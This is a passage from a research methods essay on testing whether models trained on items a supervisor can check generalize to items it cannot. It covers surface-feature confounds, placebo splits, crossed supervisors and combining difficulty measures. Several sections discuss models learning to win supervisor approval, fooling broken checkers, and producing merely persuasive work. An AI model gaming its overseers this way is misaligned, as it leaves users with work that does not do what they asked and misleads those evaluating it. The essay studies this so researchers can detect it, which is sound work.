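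Clymer and colleagues doubt that the model had learned "prefer probable text" as a shortcut. If it had, its mistakes should most resemble the untrained rule's where that rule had worked best in training, but this relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.2). When they trained on datasets where the more probable response was usually wrong, the 0.7 correlation disappeared but did not turn negative. Perhaps the model instead learned to prefer a helpful, agreeable character that is common in internet text, but they consider their evidence for this weak too. Either way, an experimenter should report the untrained rule's accuracy on both parts of a split, because training will look successful if the good responses in the hard part are also the more probable ones.

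### Length cues and six examples in 650

One pair of datasets tests length directly: the better response is always the shorter one in the training set and always the longer one in the test set. With ordinary fine-tuning, the reward model did no better than the untrained rule (a DE of 0.0), while random guessing would have scored 0.52. A method based on the average difference between the model's activations on good and bad responses scored 0.63. The same training data can therefore lead to very different results depending on how researchers use it.

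Clymer and colleagues also mixed a few target examples into the training data. For most pairs they tried, 6 examples out of 650 were enough to change the result completely. In one such case, a reward model that had been doing badly on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, improved dramatically. Length was much more stubborn. Even when 10% of the training examples broke the rule "shorter is better", the model kept following it on the test set, possibly because it memorized the exceptions. (The paper also lists this dataset among those that a few examples changed, which appears to be a mistake.)

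This makes misplaced items more worrying, because a weak measure of difficulty can misplace far more than 1% of items. A good score on the hard part might come from a few hard items that ended up in the easy part. However, the target examples had correct labels, and misplaced items could hurt performance instead if a real supervisor mislabeled them.

Larger models did not reliably fix these problems. Among models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, accuracy improved with size on the pairs that changed subject, difficulty or layout, but did not improve on average across the probing sets. Current models are far larger and have had much more training, so they may no longer have these particular failures.

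The datasets may also have contained unintended cues, since ChatGPT wrote many of the responses. A student who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with 93.8% of the labels on average but found problems in 3 of 21 programming examples, one of which had comments showing where the bugs were.

### A control for answer format

A model might also do well on hard items because it learned how to format an answer from the easy ones. Hase and colleagues tested this on MMLU and StrategyQA, two of the datasets where they found that easy examples worked nearly as well as hard ones. They had ChatGPT write trivial questions in the same format, such as which of four things is usually yellow (cheese) and whether the sky is green when it's sunny. They then used these questions in place of the real examples in prompts for Llama 2 70B and Mixtral.

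There is decent evidence that examples do more than teach the format. If they taught only the format, trivial, easy and hard examples should have worked equally well, but in three of four comparisons the best kind was significantly better than the others. Llama 2 also gained nothing on hard StrategyQA questions from hard examples, although these had the right format.

But the trivial questions also differ from the real ones in subject, vocabulary and length. If high-school physics questions help more with college physics than questions about cheese do, the shared subject might be the reason. A better control would use trivial questions on the same subject and of about the same length, such as asking which of four words names a unit of force. Hase and colleagues also did not run the control on GSM8K, where format probably mattered most.

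The control also can't show how the easy part differs from the hard part. Even if the two differed only in topic and supervisors could judge both equally well, the real examples could still outperform the trivial ones.

### Features that are more noticeable than truth

A surface feature can distort results on the hard part even if it is unrelated to which responses are correct. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that try to get a model to tell true claims from false ones without correct labels for the task itself. Some of these methods use labels from an easier task, and others use none.

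Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one correct and one incorrect, and asked which was better. They gave one randomly chosen solution in each pair an extra feature. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had reached the same answer as that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2. They suspect that the professor's opinion had more effect because it is more noticeable to the model.

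In two other datasets, the competing feature was already in the text. LIAR contains political statements labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning. When the question was whether a statement was correct, the answers of nearly all methods matched political leaning better than correctness. One type of method, which combines many directions in the model's activations, avoided this. Civil Comments contains reader comments from a news site. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers of all methods but one matched the toxicity labels at least about as well as the explicitness labels.

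The last experiment mixed solutions to math problems with normative political claims, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give the math solutions very high or very low truth scores and the political claims scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the math solutions. This share is 50% if a method scores both kinds of item alike and approaches 100% if only the math solutions get extreme scores. It was below 60% for every method that did not use correct labels for the task.

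In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post about the same work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explain some of the failures. Some methods had learned a difference in topic, mathematics versus politics, and another ended up classifying all politically liberal answers as correct. If the hard part of a split contains instructions with no determinate answer, the model's behavior on them may likewise follow topic or political leaning.

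These results only partly apply to easy-to-hard training. The purely easy-to-hard method trained a linear probe only on comparisons of numbers, so its failures on political statements could come from the change of subject and format as much as from the difficulty. The models also had no training as assistants and could not reason before answering, so an assistant trained on instructions might ignore the professor more easily.

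### The same problem in a different form

Researchers can test whether a change of layout matters by keeping the problem the same and changing only how they present it. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* did this with planning problems. In one, the user wants to mow the lawn. Getting the mower out takes 5 minutes. The user can then check the gas (5 minutes) and the parts (15 minutes) at the same time, before starting the mower (5 minutes) and mowing (60 minutes). The shortest possible time is 85 minutes.

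The researchers wrote each problem in English, as a graph and as Python code. In every form, the solution is the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. They trained models on one form and tested them on all three. Training on graphs or code did not reliably help with the English problems and sometimes hurt. On the English problems, a small model trained on graphs tended to add up all the times, which would give 90 minutes for the lawn.

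Most methods transferred from small problems to larger ones in the same form, but changing the form led to almost no transfer, or even negative transfer. So if the hard part of a split contained larger problems in a new form, a model could fail because of the form alone. The comparison is rough, because the researchers trained on 802 problems when they varied size and 1,364 when they varied form, and nobody can say what change in form is equivalent to a given change in size.

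A model that transfers poorly may still have learned something useful. A small model that trained for 40 steps on graphs and then 40 on English solved 78.2% of the English test problems, compared with 69.8% after 80 steps on English alone. So training on graphs had taught it something that helped only once it also practiced on English. Likewise, a model that fails on the hard part of a split may have learned something relevant but be unable to apply it to items that look different.

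### Predicting the split from surface features

An experimenter can check a split for surface differences before training the main model:

1. List properties that a script can extract without judging any response, such as word counts, length, answer format, source dataset, and whether the item contains code or a table.
2. Fit a simple classifier that uses only these properties to predict whether an item is in the easy part or the hard part.
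3. Test it on items it has not seen, keeping near-duplicates together so that it can't succeed by recognizing them.
4. Compare its accuracy with always guessing the larger part.

Suppose there are 1,000 items, half of them hard. If the classifier labels 92% of the items correctly, the split is almost the same as a split by topic and format. If it labels 52% correctly, the listed features barely predict which items are hard. If 80% of the items were easy, a classifier would need to score clearly above 80% to show that the features predict difficulty, because always answering "easy" would score 80%.

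A split that scores 92% may still track competence. A pharmacist judges medical responses better than tax advice, so a correct split for a pharmacist would be easy to predict from topic. But with a score that high, an experiment using the split can't separate the effects of competence from those of topic. A low score rules out only the features on the list, and only in combinations that the classifier can learn.

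The classifier's mistakes also identify hard items that look easy. If the main model does well on those and fails only on hard items that look hard, appearance is a likely cause of the failures. But with 92% classifier accuracy, there might be only about 40 hard items that look easy, so the standard error of the main model's accuracy on them can be as large as 8 percentage points.

None of the four studies above ran this test on a split by measured supervisor competence. Researchers have run related analyses on other measures, finding that word counts predicted difficulty in competition mathematics and that text features barely predicted disagreement in HealthBench.

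### Matching easy and hard items

If surface features predict the split, the experimenter can try to remove the differences by pairing each hard item with an easy item that has the same topic and answer format and a similar length, and dropping items that have no partner. The experimenter then reruns the classifier on the matched items, where it should do little better than chance. Finally, the experimenter trains the main model on the matched easy items and tests it on the matched hard ones.

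For the instruction "rewrite this function so that it gives the same output as the original for every input", a matched pair could be two twenty-line Python functions. One only adds and compares numbers, and the other also changes a list used elsewhere in the program. A supervisor might reliably judge rewrites of the first but keep missing errors in rewrites of the second, even though the two requests look similar.

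Matching can discard a lot of data. Suppose 300 of 400 medical items and 100 of 400 programming items are hard. Only 100 easy-hard pairs are possible in each topic, so matching discards half of the 800 items. The remaining items may also be unusual. If a supervisor can't judge six-hundred-line functions because they are long, few of these functions will have easy partners of the same length, and we will learn little about long functions from the matched experiment.

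Matching also tends to select mislabeled items. Suppose supervisors are right 90% of the time on easy items and 60% on hard ones, and the experimenter labels an item hard if at most seven of ten verdicts are correct. If half of the items in a topic are truly hard, about 8% of the "hard" labels are wrong. If only 5% are truly hard, about 62% of those labels are wrong, because more easy items get low scores by chance than there are hard items. Matching needs hard items from mostly easy topics, where this problem is worst. The experimenter should have new judges evaluate the matched items before using them.

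Researchers have controlled single features in this way. Hase and colleagues kept the answer format fixed in their trivial prompts, and Canavan and colleagues made the features they added independent of correctness. But none of these three groups, counting Clymer and colleagues, matched topic, length and format all at once between items a supervisor could judge and items the supervisor couldn't, so the full test is still a proposal.

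### A placebo split

A placebo split divides items by a surface feature when the supervisor can judge both sides equally well. If the hard items in the real split are longer than the easy ones, the experimenter takes only checkable items and divides them into short and long. One copy of the model trains on short items and another on an equal number of long ones, and both are tested on other long items. The difference in their scores measures how much the change in length lowers performance when the supervisor's competence stays the same.

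In this invented example, the experimenter does the same for the real split, so each row compares two copies on the same test items.

| Split | Trained on the other side | Trained on the same side as the test | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real: easy to hard | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Placebo: short to long, all checkable | 70% | 85% | 15 points |

Length alone could explain most of the loss in the real split, so that loss is poor evidence that transfer weakens where the supervisor's competence ends. Subtracting the placebo loss wouldn't show that competence accounts for exactly 5 points, because losses from several causes need not add up. If the placebo loss were only 1 point, length would be an unlikely explanation.

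The surface difference in the placebo split has to be about as large as in the real split, so the classifier from the first test should separate both splits about equally well. The experimenter also has to measure the supervisor's error rates, including false acceptances, on both sides of the placebo, because both sides can count as checkable and still have different error rates, such as 1% and 9% under a tolerance of 10%.

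Some published comparisons come close to a placebo split with measured checkability. Clymer and colleagues had pairs that kept the skill the same but changed the context, for example from answering math questions to writing a fictional character who is good at math. Other pairs changed the language or put commas between the words. The planning study changed the form of the problem but not the solution. None of these researchers measured whether supervisors judged both sides equally well, and people who can easily check a plan in English may struggle with the same plan written as a graph.

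### Two supervisors with opposite expertise

The remaining test keeps the topics the same and changes the supervisor. Suppose a pharmacist wrongly approves 4% of bad responses about medication schedules and 35% of bad responses about tax returns, while an accountant's rates are the reverse. Each topic is then checkable for only one of them.

The experimenter trains one copy of the model on medication items with the pharmacist's verdicts and another on tax items with the accountant's verdicts. The experimenter then tests both copies on the same set of new items, which covers both topics and has known answers. The table shows two extreme results, measured as the share of responses that do what the user asked.

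| Supervisor | If tied to topic: medication | If tied to topic: tax | If tied to competence: medication | If tied to competence: tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 85% | 60% | 85% | 60% |
| Accountant | 85% | 60% | 60% | 85% |

An experiment with only the pharmacist would show good performance on medication and poor performance on tax, whether the split tracks competence or topic. When the accountant supervises instead, the weakness should stay with tax if it depends on topic and move to medication if it depends on the supervisor's competence.

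Real results would probably be mixed:

| Supervisor | Medication | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 86% | 60% |
| Accountant | 74% | 78% |

The copies average 80% on medication and 69% on tax, so the topic makes a difference of 11 points. They average (86 + 78)/2 = 82% on the topics their supervisors can judge and (60 + 74)/2 = 67% on the others, a difference of 15 points. An experimenter who used only the pharmacist would have seen a gap of 26 points, the sum of these two differences, and might have attributed all of it to competence. With 400 test items in each cell, each difference has a standard error of about 2 points. Training runs also vary by chance, so the experimenter should repeat each one and use several pharmacists and accountants.

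Each copy also practiced only on the topic its supervisor could judge, so the 15 points might come from that practice. Because the supervisor's verdicts on the training items are nearly all correct, the supervisor's competence affects the model mainly by determining which items the model trains on.

To remove the difference in what the two copies practice on, the experimenter can run a second version in which both train on the same items and candidate responses from both topics, and only the verdicts differ. If the topic on which a copy is weak still depends on its supervisor, the verdicts must be the cause. This version measures the harm from training on verdicts the supervisor gets wrong, not how well a model generalizes from checkable items. A developer needs to know both, since some uncheckable items will end up in the easy part of any real split.

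The experimenter should also record how often each copy's supervisor would approve its bad responses. If the pharmacist's copy makes tax errors that the pharmacist approves and the accountant rejects, and the accountant's copy makes medication errors that the accountant approves and the pharmacist rejects, the copies may have learned to produce what their supervisors will approve. But a copy that knows little about tax could also make errors that only an accountant would notice, so the experimenter has to compare these rates with those of an untrained copy.

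Clymer, Hase, Canavan and their colleagues did not cross supervisors in this way, and neither did the planning study, so this test is also only a proposal. A cheap first version could use two small models as supervisors, one fine-tuned on medicine and the other on tax, provided measurements confirm that each makes more errors in the other's field. It would show whether the method works before anyone pays pharmacists and accountants for thousands of verdicts.

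## Combining the measures and treating items near the boundary

Of the four measures, only the error rate directly shows whether a supervisor's verdicts are right, but it is also the most expensive. An experimenter can therefore use the other three (time, disagreement and difficulty for models) to predict it.

### A worked example with 1,000 instructions

All the numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter has 1,000 instructions, each with one response from the model that the experimenter plans to train. For 600 of them, the experimenter knows whether the response does what the instruction asked. For the other 400, nobody has settled it. The supervisor is a pool of office workers with ten minutes per item, and the error tolerance is 10%. (A real split would need good and bad responses to every instruction and a separate limit on false acceptances.)

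Five people judge each of the 1,000 responses, which gives the median time t in minutes and the disagreement rate d. A panel of models also judges the responses, and the experimenter calculates a risk score m between 0 and 1 for each of the panel's verdicts. This score replaces IRT scores as the measure of model difficulty, because IRT scores require an answer key and 400 items have none.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) describes a score that can be computed without known answers. It rises when the panel of judges doesn't clearly favor one verdict, when one judge's confidence is out of line with what the other judges' verdicts would predict, or when the verdicts look sensitive to the order of the answers or the wording of the grading criteria.

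The experimenter still needs error rates for the 600 known-answer items, and these have to come from people whose verdicts were not used to measure disagreement. If the same people supplied both measures, disagreement and error would be linked automatically, since five people who all agree have an error rate of either 0% or 100%. Five new people judge each of the 400 items used to fit a formula, and 35 new people judge each of the 200 items used to test it, so that each test item's error rate is reasonably precise. This brings the total to 14,000 verdicts, or about 2,300 hours at ten minutes each, and half of them are the new verdicts on the test items.

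The formula estimates p, the probability that a verdict is correct. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, might produce

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 3.5 − 0.1t − 3d − 1.5m.

| Item | t | d | m | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a list alphabetically | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.96 |
| Copy values from a chart into a table | 9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.91 |
| Rewrite a function so that it gives the same output | 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
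| Summarize a contract | 9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.59 |

The experimenter then checks the formula on the 200 test items. If the estimates for a group of these items average 0.85, about 85% of the verdicts on that group should be right.

### Quick, unanimous and wrong

Suppose the function in the table has a known answer, and the rewrite is broken. All five people approved it, typically within three minutes, because they ran only the supplied tests. The measured error rate overrides the formula when the answer is known. The experimenter should first recheck the answer key. If the key is right, the item belongs in the hard part, even if it looks easy.

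Among the 400 items without known answers, the experimenter couldn't recognize such a case. An estimate of 0.88 is an average over items that look the same on t, d and m, so it can hide a few that nearly everyone gets wrong.

To find these items, the experimenter needs a signal other than agreement. Ba and colleagues give an example from Chatbot Arena, a collection of paired chatbot answers with people's preferences. Every model on the judging panel chose the wrong answer, but the risk score was 0.97 because the panel's judgments looked unusually sensitive to the order of the two answers. In all five datasets, on items where at least 80% of the judges agreed, the score separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than four simpler measures did.

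It was less useful for instructions. On MMLU, the panel's majority was wrong on 23.0% of all items but only 6.2% of the half with the lowest risk scores. On LLMBar, where judges choose which of two responses follows an instruction better, the figures were 37.1% and 23.8%. At a tolerance of 10%, even the safest-looking half of these instructions would be uncheckable for the panel. (The comparison is rough, because the two panels differed and LLMBar left only 83 items for testing in each trial.)

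An older family of methods estimates the correct verdicts and the judges' abilities together. One of them, GLAD, assumes in the version that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out that

P(judge is correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × ease)).

A judge with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, and 55% of the time on one with an ease of 0.1. The software estimates the correct verdicts from the judges' answers, uses them to re-estimate ability and ease, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. This works when judges make different mistakes. If they all make the same mistake on an item, the software treats their wrong verdict as correct and rates the item as easy. Giving the software the correct verdicts for known-answer items improves the estimates of ability, but it can't reveal a mistake that every judge makes on the other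 items.

### Require all, require any, or estimate one probability

An experimenter can also combine the measures without a formula by giving each one its own cutoff. Suppose an item looks easy on the first measure if people take at most five minutes, on the second if at most one of five judges dissents, and on the third if m is below 0.5. The easy part could then contain the items that look easy on all three measures, or on at least one. The table compares both rules with the formula on the 200 test items, of which 120 are truly checkable and 80 are not.

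| An item is easy if | Easy part | Uncheckable items in it | Hard part | Checkable items in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three measures say so | 60 | 6 (10%) | 140 | 66 (47%) |
| any measure says so | 165 | 48 (29%) | 35 | 3 (9%) |
| p is at least 0.9 | 100 | 10 (10%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |

Requiring an item to pass all three measures before it enters the training set keeps that set fairly clean, but it fills the test set with items the supervisor can check, such as the chart item, which fails because it is slow to check. Requiring an item to pass any one measure keeps the test set fairly clean but lets items the supervisor can't check into the training set, such as the contract summary, which passes because only one judge dissented. The formula lets strong agreement among the judges make up for a slow check, so its training set is as clean as the one from requiring all three measures, and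 much larger.

Invented counts can't prove that the formula would work better than the other two rules in practice. The formula also needs several hundred items with known answers, while the other rules need none. An experimenter without an answer key could train on items that look easy on all three measures and test on items that look easy on none. In the example, that gives 60 easy items and 35 hard ones, and leaves out the 105 on which the measures disagree.

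### Leaving out the middle

The experimenter can also use the formula to leave out a middle band. If they call items hard only when p is below 0.7 and drop those between 0.7 and 0.9, the 200 test items divide into 100 easy, 40 dropped and 60 hard. The supervisor can check only six of the 60, so the share of misplaced items in the hard part falls from 30% to 10%.

Leaving out items near the boundary is common. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) cites work from 1970 onward on systems that accept only their more confident predictions. When Hase and colleagues split questions by length or by model loss, they put the cutoffs at the 30th and 70th percentiles, which left out the middle 40%.

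It costs sample size. Applied to all 1,000 items, the formula might give this final split:

| | Easy | Dropped | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer (600) | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| No known answer (400) | 120 | 100 | 180 |

The experimenter can train on all 420 easy items, because training uses the supervisor's verdicts. But testing requires known answers, so only 180 of the 360 hard items are usable. If the model gets 40% of them right, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the 300 items that would be available without a middle band. Hase and colleagues had the same shortage and fine-tuned on only 160 items to keep enough hard ones for testing.

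Leaving out the middle band also makes the split less realistic. Users will give the model borderline instructions, and a developer may care most about those just beyond what the supervisor can check. If transfer weakens as the gap in difficulty grows, a test without these instructions understates how well the model would do on them. The experimenter can report results on the middle band separately. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) similarly scores predictions of patients' neurological recovery against actual outcomes where these are certain and against experts' best guesses where they are not.

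### Checkable items in the test set

Let c be the share of the hard part that the supervisor can in fact check. Then

observed accuracy = (1 − c) × accuracy on truly hard items + c × accuracy on the misplaced ones.

If the model gets 40% of the truly hard items right and 95% of the misplaced ones, and c is 0.3, observed accuracy is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 56.5%. The test overstates the model's accuracy on the truly hard items by 16.5 points. If removing the middle band lowered c to 0.1 and accuracy on the truly hard items stayed the same, observed accuracy would be 45.5%. This would cut the overstatement by 11 points and add less than one point to the standard error.

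An experimenter who knows c can solve the equation for accuracy on the truly hard items, but a small error in c changes the result a lot. If the observed accuracy is 56.5%, accuracy on the truly hard items is 47% when c is 0.2 and 31% when c is 0.4. The 95% accuracy assumed for misplaced items is also uncertain, because they are probably borderline items on which the model does worse than on typical easy ones.

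Misplaced items can also create apparent transfer, as they did with SGR. If training raises accuracy on checkable items from 75% to 95% and doesn't change it on the rest, accuracy on a "hard" part where c is 0.3 still rises by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points.

### Uncheckable items in the training set

The opposite mistake, putting uncheckable items in the easy part, affects what the model learns. If 10% of the easy part is uncheckable, the supervisor's verdicts are unreliable on 42 of the 420 training items. Suppose half of the responses are bad, and the supervisor approves 3% of the bad ones on checkable items and 60% on uncheckable ones. The 42 items then produce about 69% of all false acceptances, each of which rewards winning approval over doing what the user asked. Even a few such items may matter, since 6 examples in 650 changed what some of Clymer and colleagues' reward models learned.

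Supervisors' mistakes cluster, which makes them more of a concern than random mistakes would be. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the human labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preferences between responses, are wrong. It argues that complex or ambiguous prompts in such datasets draw more disagreement. By contrast, according to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model whose training labels were half random still scored 0.757 on RewardBench, a test for reward models, compared with 0.532 when all the labels were random.

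Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models to add and subtract decimals using deliberately broken checkers. With a checker that wrongly rejected answers in a certain format, the models learned more slowly but ended up doing about as well. With one that accepted wrong answers close to the right one, accuracy stalled. A third checker accepted close answers only if they erred in one direction. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, yet the models ended up worse. The experimenter therefore can't judge the danger from the number of misplaced items alone.

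The correct verdicts on the other 378 items may not be enough to prevent the damage. Egashira and colleagues also replaced the broken checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten mostly fixed the stalling, but the worst failure, in which accuracy had fallen almost to zero, was prevented only when they used it on every second step. Even then, the models usually learned to solve the sums but also kept the behavior that fooled the broken checker. A model trained on a mostly clean easy part might similarly do good work where the supervisor can judge it, but still produce work that is merely persuasive on the rest.

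Other evidence suggests less harm. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) considers wrong annotations a more lasting problem than faulty checkers, which engineers can often fix. But Gupta and Joshi report that models in this study lost only 1.5 points on average across five mathematics benchmarks when 10% of the reference answers were wrong, though the models had no way to cause these errors.

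The harm from a misplaced training item is harder to predict, so it makes sense to set a stricter cutoff for the easy part than for the hard part. Raising the easy part's cutoff from 0.9 to 0.95 would exclude some good training items, but these are usually easier to replace than a correct verdict on an item the supervisor can't judge.

### Applying the formula where nobody knows the answers

The experimenter fitted and tested the formula on items with known answers, but needs it most for the 400 items without known answers. Good results on the 200 test items don't show that the formula works on those 400.

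The same problem arises whenever an earlier decision determines which outcomes people see. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail. If a defendant stays in jail before trial, nobody learns whether they would have come to court, so a formula for predicting who will appear can be based only on defendants who were released. Statisticians call this *selective labels*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a related problem in medicine, verification bias, which distorts estimates of a test's accuracy when only selected patients get the definitive examination.

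*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates under two assumptions. For an easy-to-hard split, the first would be that every combination of t, d and m among the 400 items also occurs among the known-answer items. The second would be that, among items with the same t, d and m, those with known answers are as easy to judge as those without. The experimenter can check the first assumption but not the second, which is probably false because known-answer items tend to have short, definite results.

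The formula will then be too optimistic about the 400 items. Gupta and Joshi describe an automatic checker that rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter. Anyone who tested it mostly on easy problems would have badly underestimated its error rate on hard ones.

Without the second assumption, the experimenter can still calculate a range. The easy part contains 300 items with known answers, about 30 of them uncheckable, and 120 items without known answers. The uncheckable share of the training set is 7% if all 120 are checkable and 36% if none are. If items without known answers are at most three times as likely to be uncheckable as the others, the share is at most 16%. *Hidden Tails* (2026) recommends reporting such ranges and choosing which further outcomes to collect by comparing how much uncertainty each would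 remove relative to its cost.

### Partial remedies

The experimenter can test the extrapolation by fitting the formula on items settled within a day and checking it on items that took experts weeks. If it estimates 85% correct verdicts on the slow items and the true figure is 70%, it probably overestimates by at least as much on items that nobody has settled. Clymer and colleagues built their dataset pairs for a similar reason, but they warn that a model can do well on all of them by imitating human judgment, so a method that works on these pairs may fail on tasks beyond human ability. As a harder test, they suggest predicting the next word of a text, because models already do this better than people and the answer is always known.

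Some answers arrive later, such as the outcome of a forecast or the result of a laboratory experiment. The experimenter can record the estimates now and compare them with the supervisor's measured errors once the answers are in. Bowkis and colleagues recommend using research results newer than the model's knowledge, and point out that more of these are available for weaker models with earlier cutoffs. However, such items are a biased sample.

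A stronger supervisor, such as a specialist with a whole day per item, can settle some of the rest. To estimate how many items the formula has misplaced, the experimenter should choose the specialist's items at random. If specialists settle 40 of the 120 easy items without known answers, and the regular supervisor turns out to be unreliable on four of them, the share of uncheckable items among the 120 is probably between 4% and 23%. To protect training, it may be better to choose the items deliberately. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a model's own most common answers as its reward. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

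Formal verification can also settle an item, but only if the formal statement matches the instruction. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 faults in five benchmarks, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. The audit confirmed 398 of them mechanically. They also describe a system that translated ordinary answers into formal statements before proving them, and about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.
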